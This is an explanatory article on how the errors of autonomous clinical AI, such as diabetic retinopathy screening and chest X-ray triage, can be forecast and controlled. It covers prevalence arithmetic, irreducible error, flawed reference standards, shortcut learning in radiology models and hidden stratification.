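# Predicting and controlling the errors of clinical AI that acts without human review

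## What autonomous clinical AI is, and what predicting and controlling its errors means

Autonomous clinical AI is software that takes a clinical step for a patient, such as issuing a diagnosis or clearing a scan as normal, before any clinician has reviewed that case. Assistive AI can be the same program, but a clinician looks at its output before it takes effect. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023) uses chest X-rays as an example. An assistive tool shows a radiologist the probability that an image is abnormal. An autonomous tool picks out the normal images and writes the reports on them, and no radiologist reviews those images.

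Some machines, such as insulin pumps, could treat patients unattended before autonomous clinical AI existed. Saenz and colleagues point out that a pump follows fairly simple rules that engineers set in advance, while the newer systems run on complex models learned from data. Nobody wrote the rule such a model uses to tell a healthy retina from a diseased one. Wellnhofer (2022) argues in *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* that it can be hard to judge whether a neural network's output is valid, because the network goes from data to output with no hypothesis in between for anyone to check, and that flaws in the data can lead to output nobody anticipated.

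With assistive AI, a clinician has a chance to notice a mistake before it reaches the patient. An autonomous system acts without that review, so whoever deploys it needs to know beforehand roughly how often it will be wrong and have a way to handle its errors.

### One screening visit

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels of the retina. It can cause blindness and often has no early symptoms, so people with diabetes need regular eye checks even when they see well. LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, does this check in a primary-care office. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in April 2018.

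For example, a woman with diabetes and no known eye disease comes in for a routine appointment. A staff member, who needs to know how to work the camera but not how to read a retina, photographs the back of both her eyes. The software first checks the quality of the images. If they are too dark or blurred, the staff member tries again, and if that fails, the patient needs an ordinary eye examination. If the images are good enough, the software returns a result before she leaves. If the result is positive, meaning more than mild retinopathy, she is referred to an eye specialist; if it is negative, she should come back in twelve months.

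There are people all through this story, and a doctor may well hand her the result. What makes the system autonomous is that nobody has interpreted the photographs. Abramoff, Tobey and Char, in *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, describe the output as a direct diagnostic recommendation, on a task that only ophthalmologists and optometrists used to perform. They also build into their definition of autonomous AI that its creator assumes medical liability. That is a legal commitment more than a feature of how the system works, and it is clearer to keep the two apart. (Abramoff founded the company that makes the device, and he is also among the co-authors of Saenz.)

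A specialist examines the woman's eyes after a positive result, so she finds out if the software was wrong. After a negative result, nobody examines her eyes for a year, so a mistake goes unnoticed.

### What may act alone in late 2026

LumineticsCore is the standard American example of a device that acts alone. The standard European example is Oxipit's ChestLink, which is approved in the European Union to report normal chest X-rays by itself. It signs off the images it classes as normal and leaves the rest to a radiologist. If it wrongly suspects disease, a radiologist reads the image, as one would have without the device, but an image it wrongly clears goes out as a finished report.

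Language-model systems, built on the same kind of model as ChatGPT, converse with a patient about symptoms and history and then give advice or, in a few pilots, recommend or write a prescription. They accept whatever the patient types and can return almost anything, whereas a retinal device takes a photograph and returns one of two answers.

This difference explains how the Spokesman-Review's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine* could report in 2026 that neither the FDA nor any state licensing board lets a fully autonomous AI practise medicine, even though the FDA had authorised LumineticsCore in 2018. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, had also been paying for autonomous retinal diagnosis under a dedicated billing code since 2020, according to Saenz and colleagues.

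Both statements are true, because they concern different kinds of permission. The FDA regulates products, and it authorises a device for an intended use, which specifies the patients, setting, inputs and task. The states license people, and a physician's licence allows its holder to diagnose and treat nearly any complaint on his or her own judgment. LumineticsCore has FDA authorisation and needs no licence, since it answers one question about one disease, much as a blood test does. No software has a physician's licence. In *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, the American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, answers "Not AI". The founder of the start-up Certuma told The Spokesman-Review that he wants his chatbot to be the first independent AI physician with FDA approval, able to check symptoms, diagnose and prescribe. No such system has approval yet.

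Utah has waived some of its prescribing rules for a few companies. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled no plan to intervene, which falls short of authorisation. In the first pilot, a doctor still had to approve every renewal before it reached the pharmacy in October 2026, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). Politico's summary of that pilot, "No human involved," carried in KFF Health News' *FDA Introduces New Rules For Wearables And AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), described its eventual aim. In a newer pilot for acne creams, a physician checks the prescriptions of the first 100 patients before they go out and those of the next 400 only afterwards, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). By the definition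 used here, that system becomes autonomous at patient 101, however carefully a doctor reads the weekly list. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the office's agreements do not license any AI company to practise a profession and do not affect the FDA's jurisdiction.

MedTech Dive reported after August 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI (the family that includes language models) in a regulated way. The FDA is still asking how it should regulate such devices. Its discussion paper of 18 August 2026 places them on two axes, autonomy and the harm that a wrong output could do, according to the consultancy Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The autonomy axis runs from information that doesn't direct anyone to act, through information that points to an action, to supervised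 action and then fully autonomous action. A health risk score would sit near the bottom of this axis and prescribing medication at the top, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026).

None of this is binding. The FDA's page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance and invites comments until 19 October 2026. It also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority for such a scheme. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts have concerns about that authority where a device can perform a doctor's duties.

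The scale is still useful because it shows a weakness in classifying systems as simply autonomous or assistive. A conversation can begin as general information and end as an instruction, and Mondaq notes that the FDA is asking whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes such output any less directive. If a man describes his chest pain to a chatbot and stays at home because of the reply, the output has affected his care without a clinician's involvement, however the product is labeled.

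### Misses, false alarms and prevalence

Evaluators count a system's errors by comparing its results with a reference standard, the best available way of establishing whether a patient had the disease. For a retina, the standard might be the agreed verdict of several expert readers. A miss, or false negative, is a diseased patient whom the system clears. A false alarm, or false positive, is a patient without the disease whom the system flags. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it clears. Prevalence is the share of tested patients who have the disease.

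Here is an illustration with round numbers, which belong to no real device. A programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 10% have the disease, with a system whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. There are 1,000 diseased people. The system flags 900 of them and misses 100. Of the 9,000 healthy people it clears 8,100 and raises a false alarm for 900. So 8,200 people go home with a negative result, and for 100 of them, about 1.2%, the result is wrong. In general:

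$$\text{share of negative results that are wrong} = \frac{(1-\text{sensitivity})\times\text{prevalence}}{(1-\text{sensitivity})\times\text{prevalence}+\text{specificity}\times(1-\text{prevalence})}$$

That formula includes prevalence, which depends on the clinic's patients and which the device's maker can't control. In the table, the imaginary system and the 10,000 people stay the same, and only the number who are ill changes.

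| Prevalence | Diseased | Misses | False alarms | Negative results that are wrong | Positive results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 990 | 0.1% | 92% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 1.2% | 50% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 200 | 800 | 2.7% | 31% |

Every row has 1,000 errors in total, but the mix of missed cases and false positives changes with how common the disease is, and so does the meaning of a result. A clinic that moves the system from a population with 10% disease to one with 20% doubles its misses, even if the software stays the same. When the disease is rare, a negative result is very reassuring, but a positive one is usually wrong.

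The table also shows why a single accuracy figure is nearly useless. At 10% prevalence, this system is right in 90% of cases, but so is a program that calls everyone healthy and misses all 1,000 people with the disease.

The arithmetic holds sensitivity and specificity fixed while prevalence changes. But patients at a clinic with more disease often differ in other ways too (they may be sicker or older, or have other conditions), and those differences can change sensitivity and specificity.

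### Three things one might predict

Predicting an AI system's errors can mean predicting how often they occur, what kinds occur or which patients they affect. The same system's errors can be easy to predict in one of these ways and hard to predict in another.

The error rate is the easiest to forecast. Researchers test the system on enough patients and compare its results with the reference standard. The share of diseased patients it misses is an estimate of the share it will miss later, provided that future patients resemble the tested ones. If the system misses 20 of 200 diseased patients in a trial, the best estimate of its miss rate is 10%, but chance alone leaves anything from about 7% to 15% plausible, or 70 to 150 misses for every 1,000 diseased people screened later.

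The error rate doesn't show what kinds of error a system makes. Two systems could each miss 100 of those 1,000 people. One might miss the mildest cases, most of which next year's photograph will pick up, while the other misses cases at random, including some patients who are close to losing their sight. Their sensitivity is identical, but the first is clearly preferable. Forecasting the kinds of error requires knowing how the system fails, and Wellnhofer lists several known ways: bias hidden in the data, chance correlations learned as signs of disease, and deliberate tampering with the inputs. Such a list helps testers know where to look, but it can contain only failures that someone has already met or imagined. It is also harder to draw up for a system with open-ended inputs and variable outputs than for one that sorts photographs into two categories.

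In the worked example, 100 of the 8,200 people with a negative result have the disease, but their results look the same as everyone else's. If the clinic could identify these people, it would refer them, so a system that could forecast exactly who will suffer an error would make none. A partial forecast is realistic, in which the system gives each case a probability of disease and the clinic treats the doubtful cases differently. This only works if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the cases given 10% has the disease.

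Much of the disagreement over whether autonomous AI is "predictable" comes from people using the word in different senses. For example, an insurer can forecast the number of house fires in a city next year quite well without knowing which houses will burn. That is enough to set premiums, but not to warn the families affected.

### Four forms of control

Controlling an error can mean preventing it, catching it, limiting its harm or correcting the system. These four kinds of control happen at different times, and the screening visit includes an example of each.

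Prevention happens before there is any output. The image-quality check stops the software from assessing a photograph too blurred to read, and a narrow intended use excludes patients for whom nobody has tested the system. Catching happens after the output and before the harm, and it requires a further check, such as a second reader, another test, or a pharmacist who queries a strange prescription. Autonomous systems give up the usual form of catching, in which a clinician reads every case, so they have to rely more on the other three forms of control.

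Limiting harm means reducing the damage from errors that get through. The twelve-month recall does this by giving a patient whose disease was missed another photograph the next year. How much it helps depends on whether the software makes the same mistake twice. If each year's result were independent, with 90% sensitivity, about 10 of the 100 missed patients would be missed again. The true number is probably higher, because the same software is examining the same eyes, and whatever hid the disease the first time may hide it again unless the disease has become more obvious. Sensitivity alone is not enough to calculate how much higher. The acne pilot in Utah limits harm more simply, by restricting the system to eight creams and gels.

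Correcting the system means changing, restricting or withdrawing it after errors are discovered. This protects later patients but not those already harmed. It also depends on someone discovering the errors, and misses are harder to discover than false alarms. A specialist who examines the patient will find a false alarm, but a negative result prompts no such examination. A miss may surface a year later, or when the patient's sight fails, or never, if she moves away. A maker who waits for complaints will therefore hear about misses and false alarms in very different proportions from those in which they occur.

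Regulators have to decide how much prevention and how much correction to require. Wellnhofer argues for surveillance over a product's whole life, because some risks of learned software emerge only in use. Mondaq reports that the FDA's August paper raises the possibility of going further by accepting more uncertainty about benefit and risk before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. That would move part of the burden from prevention to correction. The exchange could be reasonable for a system whose mistakes show up quickly, but it looks much worse for one that mostly tells people they are healthy, unless somebody re-examines a sample of the people it cleared.

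## Errors that better models cannot remove

Prevention is limited if some errors would remain however good the software became. Carlos Gershenson, who studies complex systems at Binghamton University, argued in The Conversation's *AI’s errors may be impossible to eliminate* (2025) that medicine has many such errors. He had in mind a bill in the US House of Representatives that would let AI systems prescribe drugs on their own.

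Gershenson notes that different illnesses can cause the same symptoms, and the same illness can cause different symptoms. A fever can come from a respiratory illness or a digestive one, and a cold may or may not bring a cough. Two patients with different diseases can therefore have identical records. Software that receives only the records must give such patients the same diagnosis, so it will misdiagnose some of them. Gershenson concludes that it is too early for AI to prescribe without oversight, and that human supervision may always be necessary where health is at stake.

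Gershenson's main example comes from education, not medicine. His group tried to predict which students would graduate on time, using the records of more than half a million who attended the National Autonomous University of Mexico between 2008 and 2020. The best algorithms, including one the group designed for the task, were right about 80% of the time. Many students matched in grades, age, gender, socioeconomic status and other features, yet some finished on time and others didn't. Gershenson adds that more records would help little, since each extra percentage point of accuracy might take 100 times the data.

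Nobody could reach 100% accuracy with those records, because some students with matching records had different outcomes. The ceiling may still be above 80%, which is only the best result that the group's algorithms achieved.

### A hundred identical patients

Suppose the software receives identical data for 100 patients, of whom 70 have disease A and 30 have disease B. A rule that names A for all of them makes 30 errors, and a rule that names B for all of them makes 70. Naming A for a random 70% of the patients and B for the rest makes 42 errors on average, because it gets 49 of the A patients and 9 of the B patients right. The best possible rule therefore names A every time. Its 30 errors are the irreducible error, which is the error that remains for the best possible rule given the information the system receives.

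These patients would not be helped by a larger neural network or a million more records like theirs. The extra records would only refine the estimate that 30% of such patients have B.

The number of these errors is easy to forecast. Among the next 100 patients with the same readings, it will usually fall between 21 and 39, and among the next 10,000, between about 2,910 and 3,090. But nothing in the readings shows which patients will get the wrong diagnosis.

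Overlap between diseases makes some errors inevitable, but their rate stays the same as long as the mix of patients does, so it can be predicted. An avoidable error can be much harder to predict, for example if a hospital buys a new camera and the software misreads its images.

The clinic can also partly choose which errors to make. Always naming A gives the fewest errors, but minimizing their number is the right goal only if both kinds are equally bad. Suppose B is a cancer and A is a harmless cyst. Treating all 100 patients as possible cancer cases produces 70 false alarms and no misses. This policy is better if a miss does more than about 2.3 times (70/30) as much harm as a false alarm.

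Real patients fall into many groups, some much clearer than others. Jing, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Data organization limits the predictability of binary classification*, give a simple way to count the best possible accuracy for a set of records. Sort the records into groups with identical features, take the number of cases in the larger class of each group, add these up and divide by the total number of records. Here is an imaginary clinic with 1,000 patients:

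| Readings | Patients | With disease A | With disease B | Errors of the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of A | 600 | 594 | 6 | 6 |
| Ambiguous | 100 | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| Typical of B | 300 | 15 | 285 | 15 |

The best rule makes 51 errors, so no system with these readings can be right more than 94.9% of the time. A tenth of the patients account for 30 of the 51 errors.

Jing and colleagues compared this ceiling with the results of eight kinds of classifier on four real datasets. On one dataset the ceiling was 80.15%. Two classifiers reached exactly that figure, and the other six scored between 55% and 75%. This confirms the arithmetic, but the researchers tested each classifier on its training records, which gave it an advantage.

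In *Classification at the Accuracy Limit*, Metzner, Schilling and colleagues (2022) generated two overlapping clouds of artificial points and calculated that no method could assign more than about 69% of the points to the right cloud. They trained three different classifiers on the points and tested each on separate data, and all three reached the limit. When quite different methods stop at the same accuracy, the data may well be the reason.

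### The limit as a formula

The paper behind Gershenson's article is Franco, Febres and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Misclassification*, of which he is a co-author. It expresses the limit in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In words, the best achievable accuracy is one minus the average uncertainty about the class of a case, given its features. In the form that the researchers apply to data, the formula is:

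$$C = 1-\mathbb{E}_x\big[H(x)\big],\qquad H(x) = -\sum_{\alpha} p(x,\alpha)\,\log\frac{p(x,\alpha)}{\rho(x,\alpha)}$$

For a medical problem, $x$ stands for a patient's readings and $\alpha$ for each possible disease in turn. $p(x,\alpha)$ is the share of patients with readings $x$ who have disease $\alpha$, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over all patients. The remaining symbol, $\rho$, is a reference measure that sets the scale of the uncertainty. Franco and colleagues choose it to be:

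$$\rho(x,\alpha) = p(x,\alpha)\; e^{\,1-\max_\beta p(x,\beta)}$$

where $\max_\beta p(x,\beta)$ is the share of the commonest disease among patients with those readings.

This choice makes the formula much simpler. Dividing $p$ by $\rho$ cancels $p$ and leaves $e^{-(1-\max_\beta p(x,\beta))}$, whose logarithm is $-(1-\max_\beta p(x,\beta))$. That value is the same for every disease, and the shares of the diseases add up to one, so the whole sum reduces to:

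$$H(x) = 1-\max_\beta p(x,\beta)$$

For the 100 identical patients, $H$ is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and the limit is 70%. Averaging over the patients in the table gives 94.9%, as before. (The paper also has a general version of the formula, which lacks the minus sign in front of the sum. With this choice of $\rho$, that version would give limits above 100%, so the minus sign has to be there.)

The limit in the formula is the accuracy of a rule that always names the most likely disease. Researchers knew about this limit long before 2025. *Geometrical Complexity of Classification Problems* (Ho, 2003) uses the standard name, Bayes error, for the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve. The newer paper adds a way to estimate the limit from a dataset.

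### Why small samples make a problem look easy

Nobody knows the true shares $p(x,\alpha)$, and two patients rarely have exactly the same readings, so Franco and colleagues estimate the shares by counting how many of the cases nearest to each case belong to each class. The estimate depends on how near a case must be to count. If the neighbourhood includes the whole dataset, the estimated limit falls to the share of the most common class. As the neighbourhood shrinks, fewer cases have neighbours from another class, until none do. The researchers prove that the estimated limit for any finite dataset with continuous measurements then rises to 100% with high probability, however much the classes really overlap.

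The same thing happens when there are too few patients. If a dataset contains only two patients from the 70/30 group, there is a 58% chance that both have the same disease, which would make these readings seem to identify it perfectly. With three patients the chance is 37%, and with ten it is below 3%. Ho warns that a difficult problem can appear "deceptively simple" when the sample is too sparse. A developer with a few dozen cases of a rare disease may find that they separate cleanly from everything else, and discover the overlap only after thousands more patients have used the product.

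Franco and colleagues tested their estimate of the accuracy limit on artificial data and on public datasets from healthcare and other fields, but not on the student records. For most of the public datasets, the estimate was close to the average accuracy of the best model. In several cases, though, models did better than the estimated limit. For example, one dataset rates cars by six categories of information, and the estimate was well below the true limit of 100%, since a small decision tree can learn the rating rule perfectly.

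Images are also a problem because the method needs a measure of how alike two cases are. It did poorly on a set of handwritten digits, where the pixels of a 1 and a 7 can be very similar. The researchers say that finding the right measure of distance is probably their biggest challenge. This could be even harder for medical images. Two chest X-rays of the same healthy person can differ in most of their pixels because she stood slightly further to the left for one, while a small tumour changes very few. An X-ray system has a limit, but this method can't yet estimate it reliably.

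### Another test can lower the irreducible error

Irreducible error depends on what information the system receives, so it can fall when the system receives more. Suppose the clinic gives the 100 identical patients a second test, which is positive for 90% of people with B and 10% of people with A. Then 27 of the 30 patients with B test positive, as do 7 of the 70 patients with A. The best rule is now to diagnose B after a positive test and A after a negative one, which produces 10 errors instead of 30.

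*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2025) divides the error of any prediction into parts that could in theory be reduced and a part that is pure chance. Reducible error arises because the model only approximates the true relationship between the inputs and the outcome, because researchers have measured the outcome or the inputs badly, or because they have left out useful inputs. Nobody can tell how much of the error is pure chance, because nobody knows what people will learn to measure in future. An outcome that is hard to predict today may therefore be easy to predict later.

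This doesn't contradict the formula, which gives the limit for a particular set of features. Franco and colleagues themselves suggest using it to guide the search for better features. Because the limit depends on the features, a plateau in accuracy is weak evidence about a disease itself. Metzner and colleagues, for example, also trained classifiers to recognise stages of sleep from recordings of brain activity. Two very different kinds did about equally well, and the researchers took this as a sign that both had reached the theoretical limit. At most, it was the limit for the features they had computed from the recordings. Other features of the same recordings might allow higher accuracy.

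Much of medicine is also easier to predict than the graduation example suggests. Gershenson points out that unemployment, a death in the family or a pregnancy after the first year can change whether a student finishes on time. No first-year record can contain those events. A forecast of whether a patient will have a heart attack in the next ten years has the same problem. But a diagnosis is about the patient's present condition. A biopsy may find a tumour that an X-ray can't, so the irreducible error often depends on how much testing the clinic is willing to do. The clinic may have good reasons to stop testing, since tests cost money and some injure patients.

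This weakens the argument that unavoidable errors call for human supervision. If a doctor reviews the 100 identical patients with only the readings that the software had, she can't do better than 30 errors either, and she may well do worse. Suppose she has a hunch about 20 of them and changes their diagnosis from A to B. On average 14 of the 20 really have A, so she corrects 6 errors and adds 14, which raises the total from 30 to 38.

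A doctor can improve on the software's decisions if she has information the software lacks, perhaps because she has examined the patient or asked about a recent trip. She can also improve on them if the software makes more errors than the available information makes unavoidable and its mistakes differ from hers. But an autonomous system that ordered the right blood test would also benefit from the result. The overlap between diseases is therefore a reason to collect more information about ambiguous patients, whoever makes the decision, but it doesn't by itself justify having a person review the information the software has already used.

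Gershenson also argues for supervision on the grounds that a human and a machine together tend to do better than either alone, and that it is unclear who would be responsible if an AI system harmed a patient. Naked Capitalism disagrees about the combination, predicting in its preface that having doctors review AI recommendations would probably be the worst arrangement of all. The mathematics of overlapping classes can't settle that disagreement, because it is about how people behave when they work with software.

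### Errors in the reference standard

Evaluators can also count a correct output as an error, because the reference standard is often the judgment of human experts, who make mistakes. Metzner and colleagues note that accuracy may level off below 100% because of the limits of the people who labelled the data rather than those of the algorithm. They expect ambiguous categories to cause the most trouble in biological and medical data, where samples vary widely.

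If the reference standard is wrong in 5% of cases, a flawless system disagrees with it in those cases and scores 95%. A system that is right 95% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to those in the reference standard, scores about 90.5% on a yes-or-no question. Raising the flawless system's score requires a more accurate reference standard, not better software.

The effect on sensitivity can be much larger when a disease is rare. Suppose 10,000 people attend a screening programme and 100 of them have the disease. The expert readers correctly identify all 100, but they also wrongly label 99 (1%) of the 9,900 healthy people as diseased. A perfect system flags only the 100 people who have the disease. Using the experts' labels, the evaluators count 199 diseased people, conclude that the system missed 99 of them, and report a sensitivity of about 50%.

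Mistakes in the reference standard can also make a system look better than it is. If developers train the software on labels from the same experts who later judge it, the software may learn the experts' mistakes. A system that always agreed with the experts would score 100%, even though it would misdiagnose every patient they misdiagnosed. A measured accuracy of 95% could therefore come from a perfect system judged against a flawed standard, or from a worse system that shares some of the standard's flaws. To tell these apart, evaluators need an independent way to find out who was ill, such as a more definitive test or a follow-up some years later.

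Sometimes the categories themselves are vague, so there is no true answer for a better test to find. Ho's example is the lower-case letter "l" and the numeral "1", which have the same shape in many fonts, so only context shows which one the writer meant. Medical grades can be similarly vague. Retinal damage gets worse gradually, so a retina close to the line between mild and more than mild may not clearly belong on either side. Two competent specialists could disagree about it without either overlooking anything.

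### Whether complex software is unpredictable in principle

Gershenson also claims, more broadly, that complexity limits prediction. The parts of a complex system affect one another, so studying each part separately can mislead. On an empty road, a car's speed is enough to predict where it will be in an hour. In city traffic, its progress depends on other vehicles, so a precise prediction is possible only a few minutes ahead.

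Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, goes further and offers a proof that no person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. A person who could predict those decisions could also make them, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

The weak point of the proof is that people can sometimes predict a decision they couldn't work out themselves. Someone with a copy of a chess program can run it on a position and see which move it makes, even if she barely knows the rules. At most, the proof rules out predicting a smarter system's decisions by one's own reasoning.

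The claim is also narrower than the paper's title. Yampolskiy considers it impossible to predict a system's specific actions precisely and consistently, but he accepts that statistical predictions can be better than chance. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. Its developers knew that it would try to win, but not which move it would make on each turn. A forecast of a screening system's error rate is a statistical prediction, so his argument doesn't rule it out.

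How much of this applies to an ordinary image classifier? Suppose the model is locked, so it changes only when its maker releases a new version, and that it always gives the same output for the same image. It doesn't have to react to other vehicles, as a car in traffic does, and it doesn't need to be smarter than a person, because it answers one fixed question about an image.

Yampolskiy also appeals to two results from the theory of computation. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program will show a given non-trivial behaviour. But testers of a medical device need to assess only one program, which performs a fixed number of steps on each image and then stops. Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility holds that nobody can predict the complex behaviour of some programs without running them. But the maker of a classifier can easily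 run it on 100,000 stored images before it affects any patients.

The maker can't test the software on every possible image. Even a greyscale image of only 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has more than $10^{2{,}400{,}000}$ possible forms. The software always gives the same answer for the same file, but two photographs of the same eye will almost never be identical, and a slight change in focus or lighting could change the answer. Systems built on language models may vary even more, because they can respond differently to the same input.

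The maker can find out exactly what the classifier will answer for any stored image, but predicting an error also requires knowing whether the patient has the disease. In a test, the reference standard provides that information. For future patients, the maker has to assume that they and their images will resemble those in the test.

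## Errors from training data and from new hospitals and patients

Since 2018, researchers have identified several ways that assumption fails for software that classifies images or calculates risk scores. The resulting errors are reducible, because a better model could avoid them with the same inputs, but a test on familiar data may not reveal them.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the diagnosis in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Training adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels, and a mark in the corner of an X-ray can improve that match as much as a shadow on the lung.

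Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied this in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and a network in Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia and measured their performance by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

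| Training data | AUC on new patients from the same source | AUC at the other large hospital | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had about the same AUC as the networks trained at one hospital when the researchers tested it on each hospital's patients separately, although it seems much the best overall. Its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

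The difference in prevalence explains this. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, against about 1% of the NIH images. In the combined test, therefore, roughly 73% of the possible pairs of a sick and a healthy patient have the sick patient from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH. A model can rank those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. A rule that scored patients by hospital alone reached an AUC of 0.861.

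A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was right about 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the token wouldn't have prevented the network from recognising the hospital.

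Zech and colleagues then built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied how much the rate differed between the hospitals. When the rate was the same at both, the model's AUC was 0.739 on the combined test and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the combined test but fell to 0.641 in Indiana, so a developer who saw only the combined test would have chosen the model that performed worse in Indiana.

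Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so all of its AUCs are imprecise. Mount Sinai's images were also labelled using looser criteria for pneumonia than the others, which makes the original comparison harder to interpret. The experiment is better evidence about the cause, because it changed the prevalence while keeping the hospitals and their labelling methods the same.

A network with this shortcut gives lower scores to patients from the hospital where pneumonia is rare. If both hospitals use the same cut-off, the network will tend to miss pneumonia at the first and raise false alarms at the other.

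A model built for a single hospital can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray came from the wards or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, when they looked through the images themselves.

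Many early models for detecting COVID-19 were a more extreme case, because they learned from data in which all the positive images came from one source and all the negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built models in the same way, using 408 positive images from a collection of figures in scientific papers and other online material, and negative images from the NIH's 112,120 chest X-rays. The models did well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain.

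To find out why, the researchers used explanation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The marker from the positive image multiplied the model's estimated odds that the negative patient had COVID-19 by about a million.

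Anyone who knew how developers had assembled the data could have predicted this kind of failure, though its extent was harder to predict. DeGrave and colleagues expected fewer shortcuts in a second dataset, whose images all came from the Valencia region, but models trained on it also did well on data like their training data and badly on data from elsewhere.

They also warn that a test at a new hospital can fail to reveal a shortcut that works there too. Networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals as well as at the original ones. If COVID-19 were more common among men in both places, a model could do well in both partly by recognising men, but it would tend to miss infected women.

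Other shortcuts are harder to see. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray equipment and its settings, can be shortcuts. These are properties of the whole image, so an explanation map has no particular spot to highlight.

*A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, from August 2026, still describes the use of wrong cues as a major concern in medical imaging, although it supports this partly with the COVID-19 study. Foundation models, the large general models on which companies build medical products, may have the same problem. The networks in both X-ray studies were first trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, and still learned shortcuts from the hospital data. Today's foundation models are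 trained on far more material, which may help, but they could still learn shortcuts if a company adapts them using badly assembled data.

### Groups of patients that the average hides

A good overall score can hide a group of patients for whom a model works badly. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different. If nobody has labelled the kinds separately, evaluators see only an average score, which depends mostly on the common kinds.

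Their most worrying example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a model trained on the NIH images and noticed that many of the patients it missed had no drain. The researchers then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set for a drain. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, but it was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall figure mostly reflected the patients with a drain, who made up 80% of the pneumothorax cases.

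A patient with a drain is already receiving treatment and is usually in little danger, but an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. The model therefore did worst for the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

In a hypothetical example, a test set contains 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung, 800 of whom have a chest drain. The software finds 95% of those with a drain and 50% of those without, or 860 patients, so the maker reports a sensitivity of 86%. A hospital then uses the same software in its emergency department to examine new arrivals, none of whom has a drain yet. The software's sensitivity there is 50%.

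A model for hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but it found 91.1% of those through the neck of the thigh bone. These made up 13% of all the fractures but, at the reported rates, about 7 of the 12 fractures it missed.

Errors in some hidden groups matter much less. A model that sorted X-rays of limbs into normal and abnormal had an AUC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 for worn joints. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought this gap was unlikely to matter clinically, because worn joints are rarely an unexpected or urgent finding. Someone with medical knowledge has to judge whether such a gap is dangerous.

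Zech and colleagues had warned in 2018 that a model might learn to detect chest drains instead of collapsed lungs, and then miss collapsed lungs in patients without drains. So the kind of failure and the patients at risk were predictable, but nobody knew the size of the effect until a radiologist had labelled which images showed drains. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) confirmed on two large datasets that performance drops when researchers exclude images with drains.

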